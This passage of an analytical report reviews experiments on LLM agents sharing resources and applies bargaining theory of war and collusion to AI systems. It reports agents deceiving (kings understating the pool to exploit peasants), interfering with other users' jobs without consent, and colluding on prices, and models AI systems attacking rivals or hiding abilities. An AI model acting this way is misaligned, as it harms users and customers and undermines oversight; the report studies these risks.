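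GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, which ended the game and left them with about $25. Greed alone can't explain this. Ignorance of the rules can't either, because six of the models also answered 50 questions from Borah about the choice between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that earned more over several rounds, and all six got at least 92% right. Similarly, most of the models in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game could work out which choice paid more but didn't make it.

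GPT-4o came close to the selfish plan. As king, it took about $15 a round until the last, when it took about $75 and wrote that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration." Its perfect survival rate is therefore better evidence of foresight than of concern for the peasants. Many of the agents with equal power also seem to have held back until the last round. Groups of Llama, Grok and Gemini agents each earned $920 in total, which is what four agents get by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth.

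Gemini's king, by contrast, took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one round out of twelve, while its peasants did so in every round. Here the weaker agents benefited from the stronger one's restraint. But when the king could also misreport the size of the pool, it no longer held back, and the pool collapsed after three rounds in every run.

Kings in the six main models misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. A king that gains this way is exploiting the peasants' trust as well as its own right to take. Among these models, the ability to lie had no detectable further effect on how long the pool lasted, but it raised the king's average share of what the peasants left by about nine percentage points and made payoffs less equal.

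### How far the SovSim results go

Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what was left, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, since a king that takes everything in the first round, as Mistral's and Gemma's did, has a taking rate of 100% and a survival time of one round. The correlation also doesn't show that the king started the overuse. o4-mini's peasants took $27 each in the first round, so together they had exceeded the sustainable $60 before their king acted, and o4-mini groups collapsed in three of five runs even without a leader.

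The same model always played all four roles, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5's pool collapsed because its kings were too greedy or because its peasants gave up too early. GPT-5's peasants often argued in their written reasoning that cooperating was futile under an unconstrained king, which would be correct if the king were about to take everything. Putting a GPT-4o king over GPT-5 peasants, and a GPT-5 king over GPT-4o peasants, would help to settle this.

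Borah also had the models pick their most likely output at every step, which made the five runs per condition less informative. For several models, all five runs ended with the same total payoff to the dollar, so the sample is closer to eleven cases than to 55. Most of these models are also well behind the current best ones.

Unlike an equal, a king moves last, sees what the others took and has no limit on what it takes. Comparing the king with the boss isolates the effect of having no limit. In the six main models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king, so the right to take everything does more harm than moving last does alone. But no condition gave that right to an agent that chose at the same time as the others, and the right might do less harm in that case. The words "king" and "peasant" probably matter little. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels,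 the pool still collapsed in every run with GPT-4o-mini and survived in every run with GPT-4o.

Borah's comparison with people is misleading because the models' figures are their total first-round takings, while the human average of $18.16 counts only what kings took beyond the first $30. Borah concludes that GPT-4o, at $17.40, is the most human-like king and that the smallest models take three to four times as much as people. But the human kings took about $48 in total, so four of the six models took much less than people did, and even GPT-4o-mini took only about 50% more. The human kings also had no later rounds to consider, so they had less reason to limit what they took.

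### When central direction helps

The kings in these experiments could take from the others but could not organize them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the value of organizing by comparing teams of separate agents, which could message one another, with a single coordinator that served every user. The separate agents each worked for a different user but shared something limited: a budget for using AI models, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Three of these four settings make up the paper's benchmark, MAMUBench.

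The coordinator did better than the teams in all four settings. With group orders and bookings, it honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams. The table shows results for the other three. The clinic figures are success rates in booking urgent patients on time and rebooking anyone they displaced, and the rest are percentages of the best possible result.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
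|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

The coordinator has no other agents to deal with, so it isn't a dominant agent among weaker ones. Its advantage over the teams shows how much they lost by failing to coordinate. Many agents did nothing when the budget was shared, which was one reason for the loss. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

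The researchers then gave the budget teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the rest. In one version, only the leader could change jobs, and in the other, it only gave advice. Both versions improved the result at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In teams of four and eight, a leader told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator. Advice alone also worked, so the leader didn't need the power to overrule anyone, although the users had told their agents to follow its decisions.

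A higher total doesn't mean that every user gained. The instructions to rank by value included the statement that "a zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome," so a user with low-priority jobs might have done better without a leader. Some users also lost out in teams without a leader, where GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it.

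A leader also isn't always the best remedy. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a leader without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38%, while telling the agents which changes mattered most, without adding a leader, raised it to 97%. In the clinic, stricter instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 team's result to 95.3%, higher than with the coordinator. For group orders, letting only a leader check out worked no better than trying again. Agents were placing orders before reading their messages, and blocking checkout until they had read them helped much more. So a leader helps when nobody is setting priorities, but other problems need different solutions.

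### Elected leaders

Leaders can also help when they have interests of their own. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of 8 or 20 agents harvested a shared stock for up to six rounds. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed one, and some elected one of four candidates each round. The leader proposed a policy, saw what everyone had harvested and reported on it, but couldn't enforce the policy and had no special right to harvest. The researchers gave the leaders attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive.

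Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups with no leader, and their stock lasted 128.6% longer. Not all of this improvement came from the elections, because the groups also had different members. In a group of eight, the four candidates replaced half of the ordinary agents, and the altruistic and prosocial candidates harvested little whether or not they won.

The groups of 20 provide better evidence that leadership itself matters. GPT-4.1 agents without a leader used up the stock in the first round of every run, but with one fixed prosocial leader, the stock always lasted all six rounds. The other 19 agents could have emptied the stock however little the leader took, so the leader's policy and reports must have changed what they did.

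The leader's attitude mattered more than whether it was elected. In groups of eight agents running on GPT-4o, in the version that encouraged honesty, the stock lasted 5.8 rounds under a fixed prosocial leader, 4.5 under elected leaders, 1.9 with no leader and 1.1 under a fixed competitive leader. The competitive leader took about 35 units a round when a sustainable share was about 6, so its own harvest caused much of the depletion. Elections helped mainly by keeping such leaders out, since competitive candidates often got no votes.

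Groups can also govern themselves without a leader. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five agents that shared a fishery and wrote their own rules, which could include fines, transfers and expulsion. Writing their own rules raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery couldn't feed everyone.

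### Leaders who direct and leaders who take

These experiments gave their leaders quite different powers:

| Leader | Can direct the others | Can take more than the others | Has its own payoff at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | No | No | Yes |
| King | No | Yes | Yes |
| King who may misreport | Only by misleading them | Yes | Yes |
| Leader of a budget team | Yes | No, it has no jobs to fund | No |
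| Elected or fixed leader | By proposing a policy | No | Yes |

The budget leader with sole power to change jobs was fully dominant, because it could cut off every other agent. It had nothing to gain by doing so, and the group did better with it than without it. This suggests that a leader's opportunity to take for itself, rather than its power over the others in itself, ruins a shared resource. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and models differed and the budget leader was instructed to maximize the group's total.

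None of the experiments tested a leader that could do both. Suppose SovSim's king could also set the peasants' limits, and it forbade them to take anything while taking $60 itself each round. The king would earn $35 a round and each peasant $15, compared with $20 each for four equals who took the same total. The pool would refill each time and last all 12 rounds, so the survival rate would be 100%, even though the king was using its power to take most of the gains.

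## Why near-equals may still fight

Unlike the peasants in SovSim, who could not resist their king, agents of roughly equal strength can resist each other. Both would lose something in a fight, whoever won, so both have a reason to settle first. States have the same reason to settle, and political scientists have long studied why they still go to war. Much of that analysis also applies to AI agents.

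### A deal that beats war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard model. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 100. They can agree on a division or fight, and the winner of a fight takes everything. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning and each side loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every side prefers to fighting.

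If A's chance of winning is 0.5, war is worth 40 to each side and the range runs from 40 to 60. It has moved, but it is still 20 wide, because its width is the combined cost of the war. Parity by itself therefore neither creates nor removes a peaceful deal. (If A's chance is 0.95, war is worth −5 to B, which would rather hand over the whole 100 than fight.)

The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war is narrow when the costs of war are small compared with the prize. If the prize were worth 1,000 and war still cost each side 10, the range at even odds would run only from 490 to 510. The range also shrinks if whoever decides to fight doesn't bear the costs. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but AI agents could easily be in the leaders' position. If two agents ignored the costs of a fight because their users would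 bear them, only an exact 50/50 split would satisfy both at even odds.

Fearon uses the model to reject some common explanations of war. One is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting, and another is that each side expects to gain from war. Both may be true, but a side that expects 60 from war still does better with a settlement of 65. An explanation of war has to show what keeps the two sides from finding such a settlement or sticking to it.

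### Hidden strength and bluffing

If A and B are contesting 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose, then a side that believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning expects to gain 60 from a fight and will demand at least that much. If both believe this, no division of the 100 satisfies both. More generally, no deal is acceptable to both once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

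Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree on their odds of winning, so a disagreement about those odds must come from private information. Both could then gain by sharing what they know. But a weak side that claims to be strong may get a better offer, so its rival has little reason to believe such claims. A strong side may also have to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

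War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds, because one side may not know how much the other would concede to avoid it. A supplier that has to guess a purchaser's limit can lose a sale in the same way. Suppose A and B each have a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 100, and A would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A thinks B is equally likely to lose 10 or 40 by fighting, so B would concede either 60 or 90 to avoid war. If A demands 60, it gets 60 for certain. If it demands 90, it has an even chance of getting 90 or a war worth 40 to it, for an average of 65. A therefore demands 90, despite the even chance of war.

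Risky actions are more convincing than words. A side that mobilizes its troops is less likely to be bluffing, because a bluffer might not want to risk war. But mobilizing is convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that private information explains long wars poorly, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength well. Private information also doesn't explain the start of the Second World War in Europe well. The more Britain learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy them.

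### Prizes that can't be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that such a dispute could in principle have no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but he doubts this happens often. One side can pay the other, or they can link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

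Powell argues that a peaceful alternative always exists, even when the prize can't be divided. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, the two sides can instead hold a lottery with the same odds. For a prize worth 100, the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, which is 10 more to each than war because they avoid the losses from fighting.

If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while fighting is still worth 20 to it, so B will accept the result only if something makes it. This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The Claude agents that settled their incompatible tasks by a contest had the same problem.

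### When waiting means getting weaker

Commitment problems can lead to war even if the prize is easy to divide and neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B divide one unit in each of five periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 in the first period and 0.9 in every later period. In a war, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes everything that remains.

If B attacks at once, it has an even chance of winning five units, so it expects 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4. If it waits, A can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.5 from a war over the last four units, and won't accept less than that in a peaceful division. That leaves B at most 0.5 of those four units. Even if A gives B the whole first unit, peace is worth at most 1.5 to B, which is less than 2.4, so B attacks.

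Both sides lose by fighting. War gives them a total of 4.8 and peace would give them 5, so an equal division would leave each with 2.5 instead of 2.4. But to give B 2.5, A would have to hand over the first unit and another 1.5 later, when A could get far more by fighting. B knows this, so it has no reason to believe A's promise to hand over the rest.

As Fearon stresses, a declining side like B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, one fought to avoid a worse position later.

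The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance rises by 0.1 per period, so that it reaches 0.9 only in the fifth. A can keep the peace by giving B 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 units in periods one to five. In every period, B does as well from peace as from fighting, and A does better.

Under Powell's general condition, a shift in power leads to war if the payoff that the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount saved by avoiding war. In the example, A can secure 2.4 by fighting in the first period and 3.5 in the second, an increase of 1.1, while avoiding war saves only 0.2. B would tolerate a sudden rise in A's chance only up to 0.675.

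A would therefore gain by limiting its own growth, if B could see that the limit was real. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes had reason to give up part of their new strength for this purpose, and he interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains as an example.

Concessions can also change the balance of power. If A and B are bargaining over computers that they could use against each other, every computer B gives up makes A's next demand harder to refuse. This needn't lead to war if each concession only slightly improves A's odds of winning, because B can give way step by step. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as handing over the only secure backup, improves them a lot. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a concession has to raise A's chance of winning by at least 0.25 to make war certain.

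Even when power is stable, peace may cost too much to maintain. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.5, but each side must spend every period to deter an attack, and the winner of a war could stop spending. For each side, peace is then worth 2.5 minus five periods of spending, and war is worth 2.4. If deterrence costs more than 0.02 per period, both sides prefer war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

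### The advantage of striking first

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction can't help them the way it helps agents in the donation game, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

In the single-period model with even odds, suppose a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Attacking first is then worth 55 to either side, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. If the attack raises the chance only to 0.55, each side needs 45, so the range of divisions both would accept shrinks from 20 to 10. The range vanishes when the chance reaches 0.6.

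Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another sudden shift in power. A side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so makes itself weaker.

Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet their countries had the same weapons before that July and were at peace. More often, the advantage probably leaves less room for error when something else has already gone wrong.

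AI systems would probably attack through software, where the advantage depends on how thoroughly each side has searched for flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws. If the attacker finds one at random and the defender finds and fixes one at random, the attack works nine times out of ten. If both find all ten, the attack never works. Surprise attacks should therefore be most tempting while defenders have fixed only some of their flaws.

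### Balance or preponderance

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes a long debate about which distribution of power is safest. The balance-of-power school expects peace when power is even, because neither side can count on winning. The preponderance school expects peace when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side doesn't dare to fight and the stronger can usually get what it wants without fighting.

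The bargaining model supports neither view, since the range is equally wide at a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of winning. What matters is whether either side could expect to do better by fighting than under the existing division. With 100 at stake and costs of 10 each:

| A's chance of winning | Existing division (A, B) | Value of war (A, B) | Who would rather fight than keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | Nobody |
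| 0.5 | 70, 30 | 40, 40 | B |
| 0.7 | 50, 50 | 60, 20 | A |
| 0.7 | 70, 30 | 60, 20 | Nobody |

Power is equal in the first two rows and unequal in the last two, but only the second and third rows are dangerous. A dissatisfied side doesn't have to fight if its rival knows what it would accept. In the third row, B could keep the peace by giving A another 10, but if B has to guess what will satisfy A, it may offer too little. When nobody is dissatisfied, neither side has a credible threat to fight, so neither has to guess what the other would accept.

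In Powell's model, two states exchange offers and counteroffers over a change to the existing division of benefits. War is least likely when that division matches what each side could expect to gain by force, so an even balance of power is safest only if the benefits are also evenly divided.

The historical evidence is mixed. Powell cites one study that found more stability when power is evenly distributed and two that found more when one side is much stronger. Lemke's *Regions of War and Peace* found that both parity and dissatisfaction with the existing order are associated with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though how much they raise the risk varies by region.

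Power transition theory could connect these findings. According to the course text *The Balance of Power and War*, its supporters think changes in the balance matter more than the balance itself. A dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and a rising challenger wants to change it. On this view, parity is dangerous when a challenger has just reached it, because the challenger then has the strength to fight but not yet an equal share of the benefits. A study that measured only the balance of power would mix such cases, which would belong in the second row of the table, with the safe ones in the first row. This may be one reason the results conflict.

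### Power that builds on itself

A small lead can also grow if power helps an agent gain more power. *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 288 people at Purdue University. Each match had three players, who were either individuals or pairs deciding together. After every round the match had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so matches lasted eight rounds on average.

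In each round, players first chose between a safe option worth 60 and a cooperative one. With equal power, a player earned 40 by cooperating alone, 50 with one other cooperator and 110 if all three cooperated. Unlike in the donation game, nobody gained by defecting if the other two cooperated. But the cooperators divided the benefits according to their power, and after each round all the players could spend some of their earnings competing for power in the next round.

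In half the sessions, only the amounts spent in the contest determined the players' power in the next round. In the other half, the players' current power multiplied their spending, which gave an advantage to incumbents, the players already in power. If two players hold 60% and 40% of the power and each spends 10, they start the next round equal without the incumbency advantage, but stay at 60% and 40% with it. The weaker player would then have to spend 15 to draw level.

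With the incumbency advantage, cooperation fell toward zero over the course of a match. The advantage reduced cooperation among individuals by about 22 percentage points over all rounds and 27 points from the fifth round on. It had a smaller effect on pairs, who cooperated less than individuals even without the advantage.

The payoffs help explain why cooperation was so fragile. When all three players cooperate, they share a benefit of about 214, and cooperating costs each of them about 20. A player with less than roughly 10% of the power therefore does better with the safe option. If the stronger players push a partner below that level and it drops out, the benefit left for the other two falls to about 20, which doesn't cover their costs.

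The contest was also wasteful when power was equal. Full cooperation earned each player about 50 more than the safe option. But Rosokha and colleagues calculate that players who respond to one another's last moves would each spend about 42 on the contest. After all three participants had cooperated, they spent about 36 on average.

Individuals without incumbency also cooperated less as a match went on, so incumbency wasn't the only cause of the breakdowns. By their tenth match, 87% cooperated in the first round, but the average over all rounds was 48%. Across all versions, a player who had just seen everyone cooperate cooperated again 81% of the time. If the three players' choices were independent, all three would cooperate again only about 53% of the time. A player who had just seen everyone defect defected again 97% of the time.

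The players couldn't attack one another, so this is evidence about competition for influence, not war. They also couldn't talk to their rivals, and talking might have helped, since everyone preferred full cooperation to none. AI agents could face similar incentives if they spend their earnings on computing power that makes them better at earning. Setting the division of benefits in advance would remove the reason for the contest, if the agents could trust one another to keep to it.

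### Leaders and laggards among AI systems

AI systems can gain power much faster than states can. A company can replace a model in a day, and the new one can run wherever the old one did. This makes the sudden jump in the five-period example more realistic for AI systems than the gradual rise.

Rivals could also easily misjudge how evenly matched they are. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win a conflict, because the outcome would also depend on computing power and access to other systems. And a company may keep its strongest models private.

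A simple model shows when a lead is large enough for an attack. Suppose two AI systems each want to disable the other for good. An attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 20, and a finished defense stops every attack. If the laggard starts 5 days after the leader, its defense is ready on day 25 and holds. If it starts 15 days later, its defense is ready on day 35, five days too late. The leader's attack succeeds when

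attack time < lag + defense time,

which here means a lag of more than 10 days. If a defense takes longer to prepare than an attack, even the smallest lead is enough.

Whether the leader attacks also depends on what it would lose if the attack failed. Suppose it values success at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50%. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −40, the chance must be at least about 71%.

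Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacking less attractive, because a system that prepares an attack when it is actually behind may leave itself undefended. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive if the attacker has to disable them all. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of beating each rival has a 51% chance of beating all of them if there are three, and an 11% chance if there are ten.

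In Fearon's model, by contrast, uncertainty can cause war because the two sides negotiate, which the leader and the laggard never do. Uncertainty makes an attack riskier when the only choice is whether to attack, but it can lead agents who also negotiate to demand too much of each other. An AI system that hides its abilities may therefore discourage a surprise attack while making a settlement harder to reach.

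The model's omission of negotiation is serious, because if a leader and a laggard would both lose by fighting, there are deals they would both prefer. The difficulty is trusting each other to keep such a deal. A leader whose lead may grow can't easily make a credible promise to leave the laggard alone. If the laggard is catching up instead, the leader may want to attack while it still can. The model also assumes that a system has no protection until it builds its own, but people already defend the computers that AI systems run on.

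### Promises that AI agents might be able to keep

AI agents could avoid some of these conflicts if they could make commitments that people can't. In the five-period example, suppose A gives B the whole first unit and is bound to give it 0.375 in each later period. Each then gets 2.5, which is 0.1 more than they would expect from war. A government can't reliably bind its successors to a deal like this.

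Computer programs might be able to bind themselves to an agreement. A could let B inspect its code, or both could hand control of the resource to a third program that neither can change. They might even replace themselves with a single system that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, so that neither is left to break the agreement.

For any of this to work, B has to know that A actually runs the code B inspects, and that the commitment binds every copy of A. A's owner also has to be unable to retrain or replace it. Even then, inspecting a language model is of limited use, because nobody can reliably predict its behavior from the billions of numbers that make it up.

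A short program that only makes payments is much easier to check. But it also has to withstand A once A has become stronger, which is when A has the most reason to attack it. Contracts did well in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, but the game's software enforced them, and no agent could become strong enough to break them.

Unbreakable commitments could also cause fights, because both sides can then use the tactic of Schelling's house buyer. If two equally strong agents each bind themselves to take at least 60 of the 100, neither can back down.

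## Alliances and collusion among many equals

When there are more than two equals, an agent that can't reach an agreement with another can look for an ally instead. An agent that no single rival could defeat may still lose to several acting together.

### The majority game

Suppose agents A, B and C have $300 to divide, and any two of them can decide how. They might start with $100 each. A and B do better by leaving C out and taking $150 each. C can then offer B $200 and keep $100, which leaves both better off. Now A has nothing, so it offers C $150 and keeps $150. However the money is divided, some pair can gain by making a new deal, so no alliance is stable.

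Narahari (2012), in *The Core*, explains why some pair can always gain by changing the division. If no pair could gain, every pair would already have at least $300 between them, and the three pairs' totals would add up to at least $900. That sum counts each agent twice, so the three agents together would need at least $450, but there is only $300. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and here it is empty.

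Alliances can last longer than this suggests. If agreements are binding, B can't leave A for a better offer without A's consent. If they aren't, B may still turn down C's $200 because the next round of offers could leave it with nothing. In laboratory games like this, people mostly end up in pairs that split the money equally.

### Resisting a would-be dominator

Suppose A tries to take the whole $300 every round. B and C can outvote A and take $150 each, a defense that a lone victim doesn't have. A's best reply is to bribe one of them, for example by offering B $200 to abandon C.

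Whether B should accept depends on what happens next. If A would use B's help to become dominant and then take everything, B gets $200 now and nothing later. Staying with C is worth 150/(1 − w), where w is again the chance of another round, and this is at least $200 when w is at least 1/4. Even if A offered B the entire $300, B should refuse when w is at least 1/2. An alliance against an agent seeking dominance can therefore survive large bribes if its members expect a long future and foresee what will happen once they are divided.

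The weaker agents' position is much worse if A is already indispensable. In another version of the game, A can get the $300 with either B or C, but B and C can get nothing without A. The only division that no group can improve on gives A everything, because if B were getting even $10, A could work with C instead, who would accept $5. If B and C could bind themselves to negotiate as one, the Nash solution would give them $150 to share, but without that commitment A could break up their alliance by offering one of them a better deal.

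Agents can also ally against a leader that isn't yet dominant. Suppose the chance of winning a fight is proportional to strength, and a leader of strength 2 faces four rivals of strength 1. The leader has a 2/3 chance against any one of them but only a 1/3 chance against all four. If the leader is growing faster, though, the rivals have limited time to act. If it grows by 10% a month and they grow by 5%, it will match their combined strength in about 15 months.

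Each rival would also prefer to let the others weaken the leader. Suppose a rival can give up 1 unit of payoff to weaken the leader, and this gives each of the four rivals, including itself, 0.75. If all four contribute, each gains 2 overall, the same as from mutual cooperation in the donation game. But whatever the others do, a rival that contributes loses 0.25 by doing so. Equal rivals therefore have to solve a cooperation problem among themselves before they can confront the leader as an alliance.

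### How numbers affect collusion

The same temptation to free-ride protects customers from sellers who want to fix prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives how the number of sellers affects this protection when all sellers offer the same product and have the same costs.

Suppose n sellers keep their prices high and share a total profit of P equally each round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly gets all of P once. A price war then brings everyone's profit to zero for good. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

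(P/n)/(1 − w) ≥ P,

which simplifies to w ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of sellers | Each seller's share of the profit | Lowest w for collusion | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 8 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 0.98 | 64 |

Adding sellers makes cheating more tempting because the cheat takes customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profits. The size of P makes no difference. Ivaldi and colleagues add that larger groups have more trouble agreeing on a price, especially if the sellers differ. If shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to cheat. When two sellers have 90% and 10% of the market, the threshold is 0.9, compared with 0.5 when their shares are equal.

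Having many sellers may protect customers much less when software sets the prices. Where this report uses w, Ivaldi and colleagues use the weight a firm gives to the next period's profit, which depends on the interest rate. If the sellers are sure to stay in business, collusion can last when the interest rate per period is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 50% for three sellers and 14% for eight. With an interest rate of 10% a year and sellers that can answer a price cut the next day, about 3,650 sellers could collude under this formula.

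In real markets, collusion would break down well before that. Sellers may not notice a rival's secret discount, and high prices attract new sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a price war is a weaker threat when sellers expect a newcomer, because a cheat would soon lose the profits at stake anyway. But these obstacles come from hidden prices and easy entry, so a crowded market with neither could still have a cartel.

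### A pricing game with Claude agents

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game of this kind. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

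Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

The first result is the stronger evidence of collusion, because the agents spelled out what they were doing. Matching prices could also result from fierce competition among sellers with identical costs, but those prices would be close to the wholesale price. Anthropic describes the behavior as collusion but doesn't report the prices. It also doesn't give the number of rounds or compare the smaller groups with the larger ones, so the experiment can't show whether the agents responded to the threshold in the table.

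It does show that eight sellers can reach an agreement. Together with the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, it suggests that current models readily work out that fixing prices benefits them, without anyone proposing it.

### When similar agents match and when they collide

Similarity between agents can offset the difficulty of colluding in large numbers. Copies of the same model are likely to think of the same price, which makes settling on a price much easier. They may also expect to make the same choices, which would make undercutting less attractive.

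Suppose a seller believes that, if it cuts its price, the chance that all the others are making the same cut at the same moment is s. It then takes the whole market with probability 1 − s, and otherwise gets only its usual share. If a price war follows either way, the threshold becomes

w ≥ 1 − 1/(s + (1 − s)n).

With eight sellers, the threshold falls from 0.875 at s = 0 to 0.78 at s = 0.5 and 0.41 at s = 0.9. Eight very similar sellers could therefore find it easier to collude than two unrelated ones, whose threshold is 0.5. The threshold falls only if each seller treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. A seller that takes the others' prices as given will still see a chance to undercut them.

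Similarity is harmful when agents need to do different things. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a shared software project gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

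Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, but whether this helps depends on their instructions and how willing the model is to collaborate.

Identical choices waste a limited resource. Suppose seven electric cars share two charging points, and each car independently tries to charge with probability 2/7. More than two cars try 32% of the time, one or two try 58% of the time, and none try 9% of the time. If all seven cars instead always make the same choice, still with a 2/7 chance of trying, then either they all try and overload the charging points, or none try and the points are idle.

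### Competing for limited capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this problem with seven agents built on language models small enough to run inside a device. Each round, an agent either tried to use a resource or held back. The resource could serve between one and six agents, depending on the condition, and was overloaded if more than that number tried. An agent scored a point for trying when there was room or for holding back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

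Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent figures, and the software turned that prediction into a probability of trying. Johnson then varied whether the agents were identical or ran on different models. In some versions, they learned from their scores whether to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite. In the most elaborate version, they could also detect one another's tendencies and form groups with similar agents, which Johnson calls tribes.

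When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. Identical agents that learned overloaded it most, because all seven could end up acting in unison. A mixed population that learned also caused a lot of overload. When the resource could serve more than about half of the agents, the same mixed population almost never overloaded it.

Tribes reduced overload when capacity was scarce but increased it when capacity was plentiful. In a version with 15 agents, they lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40% of the agents, and raised it by 8.9 points when it could serve 67%. In the version with seven agents, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither, which limited how many moved together. When capacity was plentiful, however, the groups made demand vary more than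 it would have without them.

The agents in the simplest population decided at random whether to try, like the cars above, and Johnson set their probability of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents. This in effect gave them the right answer in advance, although they were supposed to know neither number, and it makes their success less surprising. Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations to use identical, cheap software, but this works only if somebody sets the software to the right probability.

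Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource could serve only one agent, those in tribes that followed their model's predictions won 84% of their rounds, although the resource was overloaded 92% of the time. But an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource, so most of these wins can't have involved using it. A hospital monitor, for example, could win a round by not transmitting, but its data would still be unsent.

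The experiment shows that the best mix of agents depends on how scarce the resource is. Replacing identical agents with varied ones reduces the danger of a stampede, but it doesn't guarantee that they will share well. The tribes were part of Johnson's software, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form them unprompted.

### Cooperation in large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested much larger groups by having each model write a strategy instead of choosing every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers asked for either a selfish strategy or a collective one, meant to benefit the group, and collected 9,216 programs.

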